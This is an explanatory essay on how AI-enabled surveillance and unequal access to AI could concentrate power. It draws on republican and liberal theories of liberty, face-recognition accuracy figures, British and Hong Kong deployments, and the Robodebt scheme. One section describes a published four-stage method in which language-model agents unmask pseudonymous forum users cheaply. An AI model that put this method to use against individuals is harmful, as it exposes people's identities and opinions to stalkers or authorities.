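# AI monitoring and enforcement, unequal AI capability, and the concentration of power

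## The claim, and what it means by liberty and power

Writers on AI governance use "concentration of power" to mean that a small number of people, such as officials, executives or the owners of AI companies, come to decide matters in which many others used to have a say. AI could cause this in two ways. A government or a company can use it to watch individuals, catch them breaking rules and penalise them, which gives whoever runs the system power over everyone it covers. Or some people and organisations can have better AI than others, or use it better, and turn that lead into lasting power.

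On both routes, people remain in charge of the AI. A separate worry in AI safety is that AI systems will seize power to pursue goals nobody meant to give them. An AI system that reliably did what its operator wanted would remove that danger. But it would not reduce the concentration of power among people, and could make it worse by giving a ruler a police force that never disobeys.

The claim comes in stronger and weaker versions. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe an extreme version in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to "severely disempower a majority of people", and the new order then becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Much smaller gains in power would still matter. A police chief who could silence his critics in one city would have gained power at other people's expense, even if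 nothing changed elsewhere.

### The two routes, premise by premise

Monitoring means collecting and analysing information about what identifiable people do or say, or whom they associate with. Enforcement means detecting that someone has broken a rule and imposing a penalty. A penalty can be any loss, such as a fine, an arrest, a cancelled visa or a closed account.

Suppose someone crosses an empty street against the light every morning on the way to work. They aren't fined, because no officer is there and no city would pay to post one at every crossing. If the city installs a camera, software that recognises both the act and the person's face, and a link to the office that issues fines, they are fined every day. Most people jaywalk or speed now and then, so pervasive monitoring could give American police legal grounds to arrest almost anyone, as Tokson (2025) points out in *The Authoritarian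 Risks of AI Surveillance*. Whoever runs the system can fine everyone who breaks the law, or only those who also attended a recent protest.

The argument that leads from cases like this to a concentration of power has five premises:

1. AI makes watching cheap. Software does the looking, listening and reading that used to take paid staff.
2. Authorities join watching to penalties. What the cameras and databases pick up reaches someone who can fine, arrest or cut off a benefit.
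3. People change their behaviour. They avoid the offence, and some of them also avoid lawful speech and lawful meetings that might draw attention, which lawyers call a chilling effect.
4. Rulers need fewer helpers. Machines take over work from police officers, clerks and informers, who could once refuse an order or leak it.
5. Control rests with few. A small group decides whom the system targets, and no court, legislature or electorate effectively restrains that group.

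Each premise holds to some degree and in some places, so the argument is looser than a proof. The first premise has the widest support. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance, but adds that AI does not originate authoritarian practices. The third and fourth premises support the conclusion independently. Even if citizens kept protesting, a regime could still benefit from needing fewer officers, which is the core of Tokson's argument about automated policing. The conclusion depends most on the fifth premise. If judges and voters really do control the system, the other premises lead to a strict state, perhaps an unpleasantly strict one, but power has not moved to a few people.

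For the other route, picture two plumbers who bid for the same repair contracts. One pays for an AI service that reads each new tender overnight, prices the parts and has a bid ready before breakfast. Her competitor works out his bids by hand on Sundays. She wins more jobs, spends the takings on a better service and a second van, and bids lower still. In general form:

1. Gains from AI differ. There is a capability gap, a difference in what two people or groups can get done with AI, whether it comes from skill, access, the quality of the model or the number of AI agents at work.
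2. The difference decides contests. The better-equipped side wins more of the contracts, lawsuits, negotiations or elections in which the two sides meet.
3. Winners reinvest. They spend what they win on more and better AI.
4. The lead hardens. After enough rounds, competition, elections, law or revolt can no longer easily undo it.

The last step probably fails for the plumbers, because her competitor can take out the same subscription next month and catch up. The argument is stronger where something prevents competitors from catching up, and Stead and Hobbs name several things that might. Only a few actors may have access to the most advanced models. Hardware is scarce and comes from few suppliers. By their figures, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing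 capacity. Some actors also own things that make the same AI more useful to them, such as a government's security services. A lead could build up slowly, open suddenly if one laboratory's AI began to speed up its own development, or change hands suddenly through hacking or seizure. Some researchers call this gap "agentic inequality" when it concerns AI agents.

The later sections test these premises in order, monitoring first.

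### What the AI systems do

Sania and colleagues define an AI system as a machine-based system that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence physical or virtual environments. The definition comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and covers systems that work rather differently, such as number-plate readers and chatbots.

A machine-learning classifier sorts things into categories. Its developers give a program many labelled examples, such as photographs marked "person" or "no person", and adjust the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The trained classifier then gives each new photograph a score, perhaps 0.87, and a human operator chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alert. A lower threshold misses fewer of the people the operator is looking for, but produces more false alerts about people who have done nothing.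 The score measures only resemblance to past examples. Tokson mentions monitoring software that might flag a car in a shop's parking lot after closing time. The car's owner could be a burglar, but could also have a flat battery.

Developers train a large language model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and then train it further to follow instructions. A conventional classifier needs labelled examples of each new thing it must find, but an official can ask a language model in an ordinary sentence to search a million messages for every one that criticises the mayor. The same model can also draft a contract for a tenant or write software for a shopkeeper, which is why it is part of both routes.

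An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision. It is usually a language model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action, until the task is finished. One person can run many agents at once, so someone who can pay for a thousand of them has something close to a staff. Access also depends on the model. Companies often offer frontier models, the most capable at a given time, only as a service on their own terms, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model.

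### Freedom from interference and freedom from domination

Political philosophers disagree about whether a camera network takes away liberty if nobody ever uses it against anyone, because they define liberty differently.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Berlin (1958) set out the view that most liberals start from, that a person is free to the degree that other people do not interfere with what he could otherwise do. Someone who cannot jump ten feet in the air has lost no liberty, because nobody is holding him down. Berlin called this "negative" liberty and distinguished it from "positive" liberty, the wish to be one's own master. He acknowledged that negative liberty is "principally concerned with the area of control, not with its source", so a liberal-minded despot who left his subjects alone could allow them a large measure of it.

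Philip Pettit, the leading modern theorist of republican liberty (named after the Roman republic, not the American party), thinks this consequence shows that something has gone wrong. He told Persuasion that, for the Romans, to be free was to be free of a "boss". The standard illustration is a slave whose kindly master never troubles him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so stays out of trouble more and more often. If liberty is non-interference, he grows freer as he gets better at pleasing his master, which is hard to believe.

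He suffers from domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that the other is in a position to make. The definition does not require any actual interference.

Suppose a security agency copies and stores a woman's emails without her knowledge, but no official ever opens them and she never suffers for anything she writes. She has not obviously lost any liberty in Berlin's sense, because she sends the messages she would have sent anyway and nobody stops her. But Pettit's conditions for domination may all hold, even though the agency never acts against her. The agency could use the emails to have her prosecuted or dismissed. It could do so at will and with impunity if no judge has to approve and no one would punish an abuse. And the choices at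 stake, whom she writes to and what she joins, are hers to make.

The historian Quentin Skinner used almost the same case in an interview with Richard Marshall, when asked about the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden had exposed in 2013. Skinner argued that someone reading his emails violates his liberty as well as his privacy, and that someone merely having the power to read them does too. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum has applied Pettit's idea to bulk data. According to Schneier's *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, she did so in a lecture responding to people who want to regulate the use of data but not its collection.

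Once the woman learns of the archive, the disagreement shrinks. She does not know what might get her into trouble, so she starts leaving things out. Skinner thinks liberals must count that as a loss too. (Thomas Hobbes would not have, since he held that fear never takes away freedom and only external obstacles do.)

Defenders of negative liberty have a serious answer even for the archive that stays secret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, Ian Carter, Matthew Kramer, and Robert Goodin with Frank Jackson argue that negative liberty depends partly on how probable future interference is, and on which combinations of actions remain open. Someone who can keep her job or join a protest, but not both, has lost one such combination. Living at another's mercy makes interference more likely, so it already counts as a loss of negative liberty. Republicans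 reply that interference with impunity must be impossible, not just improbable. Their critics raise the case of a street where the police prosecute every stabbing and a few stabbings still occur. Some republicans now say only that the possibility must be remote enough to ignore, which sounds much like low probability. The encyclopedia entry does not settle the dispute.

In practice, the two views of liberty differ on what should reassure people about surveillance. If liberty depends on how probable interference is, a long record of restraint by decent officials is good evidence that citizens are free. To a republican, the same record means only that citizens have a kindly master, and the remedy is to "render him less of a master" through law and institutions. Even people who don't accept republican philosophy have a reason to side with the republicans here, because officials leave office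 and their successors inherit the archive.

Skinner went further in that interview, arguing that only the absence of surveillance can guarantee this freedom. Pettit's theory requires less. Power counts as arbitrary when it is uncontrolled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals for what control means: effective rules that everyone concerned knows, or control by the affected people themselves. In Pettit's own example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice. Bob can frustrate her wishes, but he answers to her, so he does not dominate her. An archive that officials could open only with a warrant, under published rules and at real risk of punishment for abuse, would give them less power to dominate than one they could search as they liked.

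Automation might even help. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own, leave less to an official's discretion, and do not get hungry or proud. A speed camera that fines every speeding driver, including the mayor, arguably leaves people less exposed to anyone's whim than a traffic officer who picks whom to stop. But Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must have equal influence over the people behind the algorithm, or the machine may simply carry out its makers' will.

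Non-domination cannot be all that matters, either. A community could regulate life down to the smallest detail, always by known and impartial rules. Nobody there would be at anyone's mercy, but hardly anybody could do as they liked. Perfect enforcement of today's laws might produce something like this, and we need Berlin's idea of liberty to explain what is wrong with it.

### Power to do things and power over people

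"Power" has a similar double meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) distinguishes "power to", the ability to get something done, from "power over", the ability to get other people to do what one wants. Hobbes defined power in the first sense, as a person's present means of obtaining some future good. The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic definition of the second, the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance. Some theorists treat "power over" as one kind of "power to", namely the capacity to impose one's will. Stead and Hobbs use a definition that covers both senses: the ability to secure favoured outcomes, "including over the resistance of others".

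Monitoring joined to penalties is power over people from the outset, whereas a capability gap begins as a difference in power to do things. A patient who uses a language model to understand a diagnosis gains an ability, and nobody is worse off. The plumber's faster bidding hurt her competitor only because the number of contracts was fixed. A general rise in what people can do with AI therefore does not settle whether power is concentrating. If AI made most people twice as capable and a few people ten times as capable, everyone would have more power to do things, but the few could still gain power over the rest when they competed for the same contract, verdict or office.

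The political theorist Iris Marion Young criticized the phrase "concentration of power," and the same encyclopedia entry sets out her objections. She argued that power is a relation between people, not something that some of them have more of. She also thought that in societies like the United States, power is widely dispersed yet domination is tight. Her point bears on monitoring. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and found that those with responsibility spread over many parties could also serve authoritarian practices, because no single party had to answer for the result. The number of parties controlling a monitoring system therefore matters, but so does whether the people being monitored can hold any of them to account.

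## How AI identifies and tracks individuals

Before officials can fine or arrest someone for what he did in a crowd, they have to identify him. That once took a witness who knew him or a detective with time to investigate. Software can now do it from a face, a number plate or a few hundred forum comments. In each case, it looks for a match between a new record and stored ones, and most of the matches it reports can be wrong when the operator is searching for very few people among very many.

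### From a face to an alert

Suppose police park a camera van on a shopping street to look for twenty people who have skipped bail. Those twenty are the watchlist, the set of people whom the operator tells the system to look for. Every passer-by then goes through the same steps:

1. Detection software picks out the parts of each video frame that contain a face, then crops and straightens them.
2. A neural network converts each face into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, which engineers call an embedding or template. Developers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person produce similar vectors and pictures of two different people do not.
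3. The software compares this vector with those of the twenty wanted people, which the police prepared earlier from custody photographs, and computes a similarity score for each pair. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.
4. The software checks whether the highest score reaches a threshold.
5. If it does, the system raises an alert. An officer nearby sees the two pictures side by side and decides whether to stop the person.

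The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) says not to treat the algorithms' similarity scores as probabilities. A score of 0.87, for example, does not mean an 87% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Some developers score from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000.

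The system's owner chooses the threshold "to implement a policy", in the words of a slide by Grother, who works on the NIST tests. The table shows how many targets the police might miss, and how many false alerts they might get, at three thresholds if 100,000 people, including all twenty on the watchlist, walked past the van. The numbers are invented, but the trade-off between missed targets and false alerts is general.

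| Threshold | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 1 | 100 | 16% |
| Medium | 18 | 2 | 10 | 64% |
| High | 14 | 6 | 1 | 93% |

Police looking for a lost child might reasonably choose the low threshold, since a false alert would only lead to a short conversation with a stranger. If the officers who respond are armed, the high threshold looks better. A force may also choose a threshold simply because its staff can check only so many alerts a day.

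Detectives often run facial recognition searches without setting a minimum similarity score. They submit a face from footage of a burglary, for example, and the software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces in a database for a human to judge. The list always has a top match, even when the burglar's photograph is not in the database. Some wrongful arrests have begun with a mistaken match.

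### How many alerts are correct

The share of alerts that are correct depends on three quantities. The base rate, *b*, is the share of the people scanned who really are on the watchlist. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those people whom the system catches. The false alert rate, *f*, is the share of everyone else who sets off an alert by mistake. Then:

share of alerts that are correct = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

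The top of the fraction is the number of correct alerts per person scanned, and the bottom is the number of all alerts per person scanned. At the medium threshold in the table, *b* is 20 in 100,000, or 0.0002, *d* is 0.9 and *f* is one in 10,000, or 0.0001. The formula gives 0.00018 / (0.00018 + 0.00009998), so about 64% of alerts are correct. For every 100,000 people scanned, there are 18 correct alerts and about 10 false ones.

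Now suppose the police use the same system to find one fugitive in a city of a million. *b* falls to 0.000001, and the formula gives 0.0000009 / (0.0000009 + 0.0001), or about a 0.9% chance that a flagged person is the fugitive. The system will probably flag the fugitive, but it will also flag about a hundred other people. An officer who has heard that the system is "90% accurate" may think each of those hundred is almost certainly the fugitive.

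Longer watchlists produce more false alerts because the software compares every passer-by with everyone on the list, and any comparison can produce a false match. If one comparison in a million does, a watchlist of 10,000 names gives a passer-by who isn't on it roughly a 1% chance of setting off an alert, or about 1,000 false alerts per 100,000 people. The operator can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold for a match, but the software will then miss more of the people on the list.

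### Accuracy in tests

Face recognition algorithms have improved enormously in a decade. Grother's slides show two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, with the scores that algorithms of different ages gave the pair. One algorithm from 2014 gave a score that 48% of pairs of different people would also reach, so it was useless. Another from the same year did much better, at 0.2%, but still failed to match the photographs. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach.

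Good performance is no longer confined to the top-ranked systems. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes an entry that ranked just above the middle of more than 350. When set to wrongly match one in a million pairs of photographs of different people, it missed only 1.08% of pairs showing the same person in a test on border photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company that sells these systems, says its latest entry made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when identifying people from visa and border photographs. It also claims first place in searches of a gallery of 12 million identities. But people in mugshots, visa photographs and border photographs have mostly stood still in front of a camera. Street cameras record people in hats, in the rain and at an angle, so systems probably miss more matches there.

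Average error rates also hide large differences between groups. NIST compared photographs of about 650,000 people with a gallery of about 350,000, and sorted the results by sex and by four regions of birth, used as a proxy for ethnicity. Among its examples, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as common for West African women. The gaps depend heavily on the algorithm, and in another example no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

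Part of the gap comes from the makeup of the gallery. It held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had over three times as many people of her own sex and region to be confused with. That cannot explain a 200-fold difference, and the figure for West African women looks worse given that the gallery held only 10,675 of them. The rest comes from how well an algorithm tells members of a group apart. A system normally applies one threshold to everybody, so if its algorithm gives pairs of West African women higher similarity scores than pairs of Polish women, more of the West African women will trigger false alarms. NIST cautions that the multiples will not apply to galleries with a different mix of people. A police force can still learn from them that the choice of algorithm matters a great deal and that a low overall error rate is not enough to judge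 an algorithm by.

### Accuracy on British streets

British police have used live face recognition on millions of passers-by. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the technology led to 962 arrests in London in the year to September 2025, and that more than a quarter of those arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force scanned more than three million faces and had ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest.

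In Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police fixed live facial recognition cameras to lampposts and other street furniture for six months. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives the number of arrests, and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports a single false alert. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police told the BBC all their alerts had been correct. By contrast, the railway police had weak results in their trial, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

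| Deployment | Faces scanned | Correct results | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 arrests | 10 |
| Croydon, fixed cameras, six months | over 470,000 | 173 arrests | 1 |
| Sussex | 180,000 | 61 correct alerts | 0 |
| London railway stations | over 500,000 | no arrests directly from a match | 1 |

These false alert rates are very low. London's is about three per million faces, roughly a thirtieth of the one in 10,000 in the worked example. If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, at least 99% of London's alerts were correct. Critics who say that live face recognition in Britain mostly flags the wrong people are mistaken, at least about the recent street deployments.

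In the station trial, the false alert rate was about two per million faces, slightly better than on the streets. But the trial cost £320,000 and scanned half a million faces without producing an arrest. At Croydon's rate, that many faces would have produced about 184. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported that the first 330,000 faces produced one alert, which was false. Perhaps the base rate was lower because almost nobody on the watchlist took the train, or perhaps some did and the cameras missed them. The published numbers cannot distinguish these explanations, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. To find out, a force would have to put volunteers on a watchlist and send them past the cameras.

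Eight of London's ten false alerts involved black people. The Metropolitan Police replied that ten is a very small sample and that the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If four in ten were, the figure would be about 1%. Ten alerts are too few to measure the size of any bias, but they don't show that the gaps in NIST's tests disappear on the street.

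The Metropolitan Police has continued to expand its use of live facial recognition. Its later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, puts total arrests above 2,100, with 12 false alerts in the previous year. SC Media reports that fixed cameras are due in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

### Number plates and joined records

Number plates are easier to recognise than faces. The software finds the plate in the picture, reads the characters and looks them up in a list of wanted vehicles. It still has to determine whether a smudged character is an 8 or a B, but after that the plate is either on the list or not. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard describes police vehicles with two fixed roof cameras that can check plates while also watching roads and crowds. A plate identifies only the car, which someone other than its owner may be driving.

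License plate readers become a tracking tool when the operator keeps the readings that matched no watchlist. Each reading records a plate, a place and a time. With a few months of readings, an official can look up where a particular car was on the night of a meeting, even though nobody suspected its owner of anything that night.

Joining databases extends this tracking. A number plate leads to the car's registered keeper, whose name and address lead to a tax or benefits file. That file may contain a phone number, which leads to location records. If two databases share no ID number, software scores how likely two records are to describe the same person, much as it scores possible face matches. A shared rare surname raises the score much more than a common one, and birth dates that differ only by two swapped digits are probably the result of a typing error.

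A few facts can be enough to single someone out. An American postcode contains very roughly 8,000 people. Over eighty years there are about 29,000 possible birth dates, which makes about 58,000 combinations of birth date and sex, so most people in a postcode share theirs with no one else there. Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, birth date and sex uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to pick out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Deleting the names from location data therefore does not make it anonymous.

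### Reading what people write

Both of those results depend on data arranged in tables. Most of what people reveal about themselves is in ordinary prose, and until recently a human had to read it. Someone posting under a made-up name might complain in March about the new tram line outside her flat, ask in June how to treat a greyhound's bad teeth, and mention in October that she is marking chemistry exams. A keyword search for "teacher" would miss these posts, but a language model can infer from them that she probably teaches chemistry, lives near a recently built tram line and owns a greyhound, and there may be only one such person.

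Deanonymisation means working out the real identity behind a pseudonymous record. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to test how well language models do this.

The first test used AI agents with web search to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew who these users were because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and handles, and an agent then searched the web for the person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest.

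The team also tested the agent on people whose identities really had been hidden. Anthropic, the AI company, had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. The researchers ran the agent on 33 of these interviews and judged that it identified nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly, although they could not fully verify the matches.

The larger experiments used a fixed procedure with four stages. First, a language model summarizes the identifying details in each person's posts. The software then turns the summary into a vector and finds the closest candidates, as a face recognition system would. A stronger model reads this shortlist and picks the best match, or none. The last stage ranks the matches by confidence so that the attacker can set a threshold for accepting them.

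When 90% of its guesses were right (90% precision), the procedure correctly identified up to 68% of the people who could be identified (68% recall). At the same precision, the best older method's recall was close to zero. That method adapts the attack Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

Results varied a lot with the task:

- Given 987 LinkedIn profiles, the procedure had to find each person's Hacker News account. At 90% precision it found 68.3% when there were 1,000 accounts to choose from and 55.2% when there were 89,000.
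- The researchers split the histories of Reddit users in two, leaving out a year in the middle, and asked the system to match 5,000 earlier halves to 10,000 later ones. It identified a third of the users at 99% precision.
- When the system could use only people's opinions of films, recall at 90% precision fell to 8.5%. It was 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts, and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

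In most of these tests every person being sought really was among the candidates, which would rarely be true for a police force or a stalker. Lermen and colleagues therefore rewrote precision to include *π*, the probability that a match exists:

precision = (*π* × TPR) / (*π* × TPR + *π* × FMR + (1 − *π*) × FPIR)

TPR is recall, and FPIR is how often the system names somebody when the right person is not among the candidates. The formula is the earlier one for alerts with one extra term, FMR, for cases where the right person is among the candidates but the system picks someone else. Even when only one search in 10,000 had a true match, a version of the procedure without the final ranking step could keep 90% precision if the attacker set the threshold high enough, though it then found about 9% of the people who could be found.

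Recall is likely to be lower in real cases, as the researchers acknowledge. People who advertise their LinkedIn page on a forum are not very worried about anonymity, and they probably reveal more in their posts than a careful dissident would. Two halves of one Reddit account also resemble each other more than a person's public and secret accounts do. The researchers project about 35% recall among a million Reddit candidates, but they call this estimate coarse. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over better to real cases. However, newer models have since overtaken those used in the experiments, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Someone with ten years of chatty posts under one pseudonym should assume that a motivated stranger can identify her, though someone who posts rarely and reveals little may still be safe.

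The models relied on the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but they cost less. Each agent run cost the researchers between $1 and $4. Suppose a government wants to know who is behind 100,000 accounts. If an analyst costs $50 an hour and needs three hours per account, the work would cost $15 million and take 300,000 hours, or about 170 people working for a year. Agents would cost $100,000 to $400,000. The wage and the three hours are guesses, but even if an analyst needed only half an hour per account, the agents would cost less than a sixth as much.

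Checking the answers would then cost more than producing them. If those accounts were as easy to identify as the Hacker News profiles, the agents would name someone for about 74,000 of them, and about 7,400 of those names would be wrong. Having a person spend fifteen minutes checking each name would add roughly $925,000. An agency on a tight budget would be tempted to skip the check, which would leave someone else's opinions in the files of about 7,400 people.

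Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies could get their models to refuse such requests, because each stage of the procedure looks like innocent summarising, searching or ranking. They think websites could help somewhat by limiting how fast outsiders can download posts in bulk.

### From single cameras to a city

Hong Kong switched on face recognition across its police camera network, SmartView, on 16 November 2026, according to *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried by Noovo Info. The authorities plan to have 60,000 cameras by 2028, about one for every 125 residents.

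AFP puts the present network at more than 5,000 cameras, whereas Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, puts it at more than 10,000. They may be counting different things. RTHK's *Police hope to adopt CCTV facial recognition this year* (2026) reports that there were about 11,000 cameras at the end of 2025, of which the police had installed 5,000 and other government departments 6,000. The plan to add 20,000 cameras a year, bringing the network to 60,000, includes connecting cameras that other departments already own, according to Information for Practice's *Hong Kong police may add facial recognition to CCTV cameras this year*.

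Hong Kong police say they lack the computing power to run face matching on all 60,000 cameras, and that an officer of at least inspector rank must approve each use, according to a digest of the local press, *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026). They describe two uses. In a live search, the system raises an alert when a particular person appears. During a trial in October, police entered the photograph of a missing care-home resident in their eighties and found the person within an hour and a half of the report. In a retrospective search, officers enter a face to find where it appeared in stored footage.

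Retrospective searches matter more for tracking, because police do not have to know in advance whom they will want to follow. Hong Kong generally deletes footage after about a month but keeps face recognition data for up to 180 days. Months after the footage is deleted, police could therefore still look up when and where someone they had searched for passed a camera. Once police connect the cameras of shopping malls to the network, officers will also be able to view mall footage from their desks, instead of going to the mall and filling in forms as they do now.

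Police credit SmartView with helping to solve 2,192 cases and arrest 2,831 people by the end of October 2026. Face recognition had not yet been switched on, so those figures reflect the use of ordinary cameras and are almost no help in judging face recognition. The police told Zhao's newspaper, the state-run Global Times, that the network is also meant to safeguard national security, a term that has covered a good deal of peaceful dissent in Hong Kong since Beijing imposed a security law in 2020.

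### If the errors disappeared

Supporters of these systems often answer criticism by pointing to falling error rates, and this is a reasonable argument. With fewer false alerts, the police stop, question or arrest fewer innocent people. An algorithm whose error rates differ less between groups also spreads the remaining mistakes more fairly. Objections to face recognition based only on misidentification therefore weaken as error rates fall.

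But a more accurate system is also better at following people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a woman passes ten cameras on her way to a political meeting, and each recognises her 90% of the time. If the misses are independent, the operator gets her complete route on about 35% of such trips. If each camera recognises her 99% of the time, that rises to about 90%. If the operator only wants to know whether she was in the district, even cameras that recognise her half the time will almost certainly identify her at least once.

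Operators can also use an improvement in accuracy to lengthen their watchlists. If the rate of false matches per comparison falls to a tenth of what it was, a police force can keep the same watchlist and get a tenth of the false alerts, or put ten times as many people on it and get as many false alerts as before. A list that began with people wanted for rape could grow to include people with unpaid fines, or people who organise marches, without giving officers more false alerts to deal with.

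High error rates also limit what a government can do. The search for one person in a million failed because it produced about a hundred false alerts for every correct one, and officers had to check them all. If the false alert rate fell from one in 10,000 to one in ten million, 90% of the alerts in that search would be correct. The police could then routinely search a whole city for one named person, whether a kidnapper or a journalist's source.

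## How an automated flag becomes a penalty

A face match, or a mismatch between two databases, does no harm until someone acts on it. What happens next depends on the procedure around the software, so the same mistake can lead to a short conversation for one person and three months in jail for another.

Suppose a benefits office suspects that a man has a job he never declared. A typical case goes through six steps:

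1. Software scores his file, or simply notes that two records disagree. Nobody has to prove anything yet, and delay costs him nothing.
2. A decision rule turns the score into a case, for instance whenever the records differ by more than $1,000. The office sets the rule and rarely has to justify it to the people it covers.
3. An official may check the case. The burden of proof is still on the office, which also pays for delay, in wages and in money it hasn't yet collected. That gives it a reason to rush the check or drop it.
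4. The office sends him a notice. If he has to explain himself by a deadline, and the office treats silence as an admission, the burden of proof has moved to him. Delay now hurts him too, because old payslips get harder to find.
5. The office imposes the penalty, perhaps by keeping back part of his benefit. If it does this before anyone has heard his side, he pays for every further week of delay.
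6. He appeals. He usually has to show that the decision was wrong, and an office that already has his money has little reason to hurry.

In a criminal trial, by contrast, the prosecution has to prove its case before a judge can punish anyone. (A defendant who waits for trial in jail still pays for the delay.)

### Robodebt

Australia's government ran an automated debt-recovery scheme, Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated it, and Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces its description of the process.

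The Department of Human Services compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that benefit recipients had declared. For the first three tax years it covered, the comparison flagged 866,857 possible overpayments. The department told recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period under review and treated the result as their actual earnings for each fortnight.

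Suppose a casual kitchen hand at a sports stadium works 13 fortnights a year, during the season, and earns A$2,000 in each. In the other 13 she has no shifts, correctly declares no income and claims a benefit. The stadium keeps her on its books all year, so it reports A$26,000 for the full 26 fortnights. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100, until it reaches zero.

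| | Each fortnight without shifts | Each fortnight with shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Her real earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Her earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | none claimed |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | A$50 | none claimed |

On an income of A$1,000, the benefit would be 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights without shifts, or A$5,850 in total. A 10% penalty brings the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

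Averaging fails for her because the law assesses the benefit one fortnight at a time, and averaging moves half her wages into fortnights when she had none. It would have done no harm if she had earned the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the method for the inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students had a similar problem, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he had warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

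Before Robodebt, the department had used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. Its officers had also examined files and used legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, from up to five years earlier, though nobody had told them to keep it. A whistleblower said officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already sent in.

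Collection was also largely automatic. Recipients had 28 days after a debt notice to arrange repayment before the department began withholding part of their benefit. It could also take former recipients' tax refunds, and it used private debt collectors to pursue people who did not respond. The Commission knew of a number of people with alleged debts who had died by suicide, and found that neither responsible department had reviewed the scheme as a whole in response to their deaths.

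The department could have known early how bad the errors were, because its pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. A Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for repayment.

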